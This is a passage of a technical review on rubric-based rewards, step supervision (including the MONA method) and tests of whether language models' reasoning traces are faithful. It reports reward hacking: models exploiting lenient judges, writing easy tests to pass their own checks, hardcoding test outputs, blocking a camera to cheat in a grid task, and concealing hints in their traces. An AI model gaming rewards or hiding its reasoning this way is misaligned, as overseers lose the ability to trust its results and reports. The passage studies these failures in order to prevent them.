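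In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, the investment company Vanguard built a reward from about 100 graded examples. Experts scored reworded search queries and explained their scores, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria. When the team combined these criteria with a measure of whether the search found the answer, rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. Search results improved by up to 6.7%. The method was meant for finance, but the team tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of partial credit than for the value of financial expertise.

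Writing good criteria takes skill. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts do it at Surge AI, which sells this kind of data. The expert first reads several model responses and restates what the user wants. For example, if someone summarizes an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, a list of beginner's vocabulary shouldn't earn points. The expert then marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees. Next, the expert edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One judge failed a poem under the criterion "avoid alliteration" because it contained the words "his heart", so the criterion's writer had to define alliteration.

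Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and it gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of instruction following. The tasks were mostly business writing and scheduling. HealthBench, a larger collection for medicine, has 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations.

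Few fields have anything like that, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers in medicine and science. It isn't clear how much worse these criteria are than ones experts would write. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), rubrics that matched experts' criteria less closely were almost as good at predicting which of two answers people preferred. Perhaps the experts' extra criteria matter little, or perhaps a test of preferences can't detect what they add. For example, a patient choosing between two answers might not notice a missing warning that a physician would have required.

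### How rubrics go wrong

A rubric gives reliable scores only if the model applying it judges accurately. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives credit for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required content. Suppose four attempts score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.65. If the second attempt's score includes 0.1 of vacuous credit, its true score is 0.6 and the true mean is 0.625. Because the recorded score is above the recorded mean, GRPO reinforces an attempt it should have discouraged.

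Better rubrics may not stop a model from exploiting the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), rubrics written by a stronger model raised one judge's score from 87.8 to 89.7. Models trained against rubric-guided judges still learned to write answers that earned high rewards but that the stronger model rated poorly. The rubric-guided judges gave verdicts without reasoning first.

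In psychiatry, the weak point was clinical accuracy. Five psychiatrists wrote a rubric for *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It scores five parts of clinical reasoning, such as interpreting symptoms and choosing treatment, plus clarity and organization. Each clinical part earns 0 or 2 points, while clarity and organization earn −1 or 1 each. An accurate answer that is unclear and disorganized therefore gets 10 − 2 = 8 points, and a clear, organized answer with every clinical part wrong gets 2.

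The researchers trained a reward model to apply this rubric, then compared its preferences with those of three clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. Where both had a preference, the model's matched the clinicians' 100% of the time on clarity, 97.2% on organization, and only 71.7% on clinical accuracy. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

The trained model's answers show a similar pattern. When it got a question wrong that the original model had got right, clinicians rated its answer less accurate but clearer and better organized. Overall, it made fewer clinical errors than the original model on 48.9% of questions and more on 22.3%.

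### Rubrics compared with imitation

Lin and colleagues also compared their reward with fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO at four model sizes, and it did best at each. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 32.4% on difficult multiple-choice questions, up from 28.3% before training and slightly above the 30.9% scored by 300 medical students. The reward beat the other two methods by only about one to two points.

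Oddly, whether a model got a question right after training also had almost no correlation with whether it had got that question right before. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward reorganized the models' responses. It could also mean that the models were often guessing, since the researchers had selected questions that many models got wrong, and guessing among four options would score 25%.

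*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports a much larger gap. An 8-billion-parameter model earned 26.1% of the available rubric points before training, 41.8% after fine-tuning and 71.7% after reinforcement learning with rubrics. The test favored reinforcement learning because that method had trained the model to maximize the same kind of score.

In law, fine-tuning on written reasoning can give the conclusion too little weight. If a trace has 950 tokens and the conclusion has 50, the conclusion supplies only 5% of the terms in the loss. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts for length so that the reasoning and the conclusion both carry weight, then continues with reinforcement learning and drops any extra reward that stops helping.

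Rubrics can also come from reasoning that experts have already written. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In an insurance case, for example, the main issue is whether the company must pay. That depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was external. A model that predicts the court's order earns 5 points. It earns up to 2 more for mentioning the issues the court considered and up to 3 more for resolving them as the court did.

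Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this score made its conclusions more accurate, but the model mentioned fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid doubtful issues because a mistake on one can make the final order wrong. In a case with four issues, mentioning one earns 0.5 points, and resolving it correctly earns another 0.75. If the model would resolve it correctly half the time, mentioning it adds 0.875 points on average. But mentioning it lowers the expected total score if it reduces the chance of a correct order by more than 17.5 percentage points. This reward therefore encourages the wrong kind of caution, because a client would usually want to know about the doubtful issues.

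None of these studies compared models trained with traces and rubrics that took experts equal time to write. Lee and colleagues could have come close to this test by also fine-tuning a model on the courts' reasoning. For now, the evidence slightly favors rubrics for a model that can already produce reasonable attempts. As with step grading, traces remain the better choice for teaching steps that the model never takes.

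### Grades for whole proofs

Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score whole proofs and trained a grader on the scores. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later grader, trained with similar scores, that is rewarded for how well its analysis agrees with an expert's as well as for the right verdict. The grader reads each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if the grader accepts it every time.

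This strictness catches more flawed proofs but also rejects more sound ones. If a single reading misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, eight independent readings all miss it only 1.7% of the time. But if each reading accepts a sound proof 95% of the time, all eight accept it only 66% of the time. The method therefore suits cases where accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a sound one. The grader scored 82.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, well above GPT-5.5.

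AI graders trained only to match experts' verdicts may not learn the reasoning behind them. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model for giving the same verdict as the reference grade. The model's grading improved, but the researchers suspect it mainly learned to notice missing justifications and set a better threshold for accepting a proof, rather than to follow the mathematics more deeply.

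### When agreement counts as being right

Most of these studies measure success by agreement with people. How meaningful that agreement is depends on whether the task has a correct answer that people could get wrong.

Suppose an expert gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Ranking models by how often they agree with the expert would put a model that copies all of the expert's judgments, including the mistakes, above a model that is always right, because the first agrees 100% of the time and the second only 90%. Using the majority vote of three such experts as the standard raises its accuracy to 97.2%, but only if their mistakes are independent, and doctors who trained from the same textbook may all miss the same disease.

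High agreement between experts doesn't make up for the lack of an answer key. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely when they marked answers with Lee and colleagues' rubric, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows the rubric was clear, but not that the court had decided correctly, and a higher court might reverse the judgment.

For some decisions, the right answer depends mostly on what people want. If nearly everyone would pay an extra cent for the flour, a shopping assistant that refuses has failed. Even for such decisions, matching how often people refuse can be the wrong goal. In the exceptions study, 59.6% of participants would deliver a pizza to a customer just outside the delivery area. A model that matched them exactly would serve about six in ten customers who made the same request and turn away the other four. Most businesses would rather have one consistent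 policy, but the participants' answers don't determine which policy to choose.

It's better to wait for a fact that will emerge later. A developer can test a medical model on old referral letters for patients who have since received a firm diagnosis, after removing any mention of the diagnosis. A lender can check which borrowers repaid, though it won't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

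When no outcome will ever show whether an answer is right, experts who didn't write the training material should compare the answers without knowing their source. They should score correctness separately from clarity, because a model can improve one while damaging the other. It also helps to include answers by other experts. If specialists prefer the model's answer to a colleague's about half the time, the model has, in their judgment, reached the level of their peers. The person or system that supplied the reward in training shouldn't also be the final judge.

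## Whether supervised reasoning is sound, used and safer

Comparing a model's conclusions with an answer key or an expert's judgment doesn't test the reasoning behind them. A developer who has paid for supervised steps will also want to know whether the model's traces are sound (their steps are correct), used (the answers depend on them) and checkable (a reader can get from the trace to the answer without guessing).

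A trace can have one of these properties and lack another. A model that has memorized the price of 12 pens may write 12 / 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8, but it would have answered 8 without those steps, so its trace is sound but unused. If a model actually gets 8 by computing 12 − 4 and writes that down, its trace is used but unsound. If it instead writes only "group the pens and apply the price", nobody can check how it reached 8.

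The trace error that Uesato and colleagues measured covers only whether the reasoning is sound. Whether a model uses its trace is a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through it, rather than going directly from the question to the answer.

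### The safety argument

Some researchers favored supervising steps because they thought it was safer, before there was much evidence that it improved accuracy. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun contrast two ways of building an AI system. Developers can adjust the whole system until its results score well, or divide the task into parts that people understand and supervise the work on each part.

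The argument is that any score for results is a stand-in for what people want, so it may be high even when the results are bad. A more capable system can find more ways to raise the score, and tampering with a sensor or misleading the scorers may be easier than doing the job. Training that rewards only results will reinforce those methods too. If people have to approve each step on its merits, the system has less room to reach a good score by means that nobody would accept.

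Supervising steps also works when results come too late to learn from, as with the effects of a vaccine over several decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A researcher would define the question, search for studies, discard irrelevant or badly designed ones, and summarize the rest. Someone can check each step without knowing the final answer.

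They also doubt that the approach will prevail. Training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve its score on that measure, and in image and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Competition therefore pushes developers toward rewarding results. Ought's successor, the research-software company Elicit, still favors supervising reasoning steps directly.

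Harmless-looking steps can also add up to a harmful plan. Approving each step protects people only if they can tell what the steps will lead to, or if training gives the system no reason to combine steps in this way.

### MONA

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for later ones, even when every step is graded. A model can therefore still learn to take an early step because it makes high scores on later steps easier to get.

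Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If rᵢ is the reward for step i and the task has T steps, the two methods credit the step with

ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

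In one of the team's three toy settings, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With invented numbers, the incentives look like this:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
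|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training gives the model an incentive to write easy tests, and MONA removes it. The experiment matched this prediction, although both methods used the same rewards. The model from ordinary training wrote easy tests and earned more reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. MONA avoided this problem without requiring the overseer to notice that the tests were too easy.

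Another setting is a small grid with two boxes, where a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box pushed in adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so an intended solution that takes 10 moves scores 0.90. A program that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes in 25 moves scores 1.75. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in DeepMind's released results for a neural network, ordinary training led to this kind of cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the network never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

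Perfect approval came from a known good strategy, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced this approval with a learned overseer. The best version still showed no cheating, but the network did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that a network that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. This was also a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

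Even with a good overseer, a model trained with MONA can't learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They expected ordinary training to earn more reward than MONA almost by definition. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

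The method also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output.

MONA prevents this cheating only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on how the task turns out. In the third setting, on loan decisions, the team replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, and the cheating came back. This rules out step labels made from sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's. Those labels are cheap, but a developer who wants MONA's protection has to pay for judgments made before the outcome is known, by experts or by models that imitate them.

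### Measuring whether a model uses its trace

An overseer who approves written steps also needs to know that the answer depends on them. Researchers test this by changing a trace and measuring the effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the trace short in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Suppose a trace has T tokens. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability with the whole trace. The causal importance of the reasoning is

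CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each probability from the mean of the two.

For a small example, we can cut a trace at four points instead of at every token:

| Part of the trace kept | Chance of answering 8, model A | Chance of answering 8, model B |
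|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10% | 85% |
| First half | 10% | 90% |
| First three quarters | 50% | 90% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

For model A, the four divergences are 0.37, 0.37, 0.10 and 0 (with natural logarithms), so its CIR is 0.21. Model B's CIR is below 0.001, because it would have answered 8 almost regardless of what it wrote.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a trace can be checked. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. "12 / 3 = 4, 4 × 2 =" should score 1, since it leads to 8 either way. "Group the pens and apply the price" should score 0. But unsound reasoning such as "12 − 4 =" would also score 1, so sufficiency doesn't measure soundness.

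### What answer-only reward does to the trace

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 reasoning tasks, including puzzles, and rewarded only correct answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In another run, on one type of puzzle, a Llama model's reasoning trace shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

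Often the model didn't need to reason. The researchers trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 percentage points better than the ones that wrote traces. On the other tasks, the copies that wrote traces did 18 points better.

On the most difficult level of MATH, however, answer-only reward raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Answer-only reward therefore seems to preserve useful reasoning when the task requires it, but to let it weaken when the model can find a shortcut.

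*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) also found that 49.7% of outputs from 12 open reasoning models were unfaithful. The test inserted plausible but flawed reasoning at the start of a model's trace. An output counted as faithful only if the model's reasoning or answer changed in response and the model never contradicted itself without explanation. Most failures were due to contradictions. The measure may be too strict for a model that notices the flaw and returns to its original reasoning, since nothing then changes.

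Han and colleagues compared related models and found that fine-tuning tended to preserve faithfulness, while adding reinforcement learning could reduce it even when accuracy stayed high. Accuracy had no significant relationship with faithfulness once they accounted for the model and the task, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model's explanations can be trusted.

### A few traces first

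To repair the damage, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero. They fine-tuned the model on a few traces, without the final answers, before rewarding correct answers as before. The approximate results at the end of training were:

| Traces used first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
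| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at about 30% without traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a small Llama model, which became more faithful and learned better from scarce or unreliable data when it had first been fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

OpenAI's o3-mini, instructed to explain each step as a teacher would, wrote the traces that Yu and colleagues call "expert". We don't know whether traces written by people would work as well, particularly since small sets of human solutions did badly in NVIDIA's experiment. A company could afford to test this, since 64 expert traces would cost about $31,000 at the earlier estimate of $484 each.

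### Rewarding a model for using its trace

Yu and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no traces. They added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Raising either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same.

A different team, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), found in *CRoS* that rewarding causal importance can make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. The model solved 34.2% of the new puzzles with the causal importance reward, compared with 41.8% with answer-only reward. Its traces averaged 316 tokens instead of 1,890, and fewer of their steps contained useful information. On new examples of the puzzles it had trained on, the model was only 2 points behind, so testing on familiar tasks could easily miss the harm.

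Cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning, so a model scored on whether cuts change its answer can raise its score by writing little of use. Its answer then stays close to a guess, which is likely to change wherever the cut falls. A reward based on planting mistakes in the trace has a similar weakness, because a model that corrects the mistakes gets a lower score. After training with that reward, the Gemma model corrected itself less often.

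The CRoS team therefore shuffled the lines of the trace without changing their content, and rewarded correct attempts more when shuffling made the answer less likely. This raised accuracy on the new puzzles to 46.8%. The researchers also tested whether the trace disclosed what had influenced the answer, by putting hints in the questions, such as a professor's supposed answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, up from 20.2% before training. Answer-only reward had lowered the figure to 18.8%.

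However, He and colleagues found that a finished trace can work equally well in any order. Such a trace would get a low score on the shuffling test even if the model needed every line.

Greater dependence on the trace also made the model less safe. The model trained with shuffling followed misleading hints more often than the one trained on answers alone, and was less likely to decline questions that have no good answer. The CRoS team suggest that a model that relies on its trace will repeat whatever it wrote there in its final response, including an answer it should have withheld.

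### Forecasting which research idea will work

A model can also stop reasoning on a task that calls for judgment, unlike the puzzles, which have definite solutions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models two research ideas and asked which would score higher on a particular benchmark. The published results supplied the answers for 11,488 pairs. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea when shown the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

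An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for its final answers reached 72.7%, but partway through training it stopped writing reasoning. When the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each prediction.

They then fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces before the reinforcement learning. A language model extracted some of these traces from research papers that explained why one method beat another, and GPT-5 wrote the others. When trained first on the extracted traces, the model kept its reasoning coherent and reached 71.35% accuracy. These traces covered only 170 pairs of ideas, but they are closer to experts' written reasoning than o3-mini's explanations are.

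But when the same start was followed by a different version of the reinforcement learning method, the traces shrank again, to superficial reasons such as one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. This model also scored 71.35%. On a separate test set built by other researchers, it scored 67.5%, while the model with coherent reasoning scored 61.8%. The coherent traces made the forecasts easier to read, but there is no sign that they made the forecasts more accurate. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave the best result on the original test, 77.1%.

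### Learned style and rewarded appearances

Mule and colleagues say their first stage is meant to teach a "style" of scientific argument. The main objection to relying on imitated reasoning is that a model can learn only the style, writing "this idea reduces variance, so it will probably do better" without having worked anything out. The maze experiments with swapped traces showed that training on traces can raise accuracy even when the trace has nothing to do with the problem.

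The effects of o3-mini's traces probably weren't all due to style, because the model's answers came to depend more on what it wrote and its accuracy rose. Mule and colleagues judged their traces by reading them, which can't show whether the model would have made the same predictions without the traces.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can also make that reasoning less informative about its behavior. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accounts for this risk in its choice of what to grade.

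### Checks to run on a trained model

A developer can run these checks before and after each stage of training, on tasks the model hasn't trained on:

- Have an expert measure trace error on a sample of correctly answered problems.
- Cut the traces short, and separately replace them with neutral filler. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses this comparison to tell whether a model depends on the content of its reasoning or only on having a block of text there.
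- Plant a mistake in a trace. The model should either follow it to a different answer or point it out.
- Remove the question and the final answer, then ask a reader to work out the answer from the trace.
- Add a misleading hint to the question. If the answer changes, see whether the trace mentions the hint.
- Train a copy to answer directly. If it does just as well, the traces probably aren't contributing much to the answers.
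- Score the results with a test that played no part in the reward, as DeepMind did with its separate set of programming tests.
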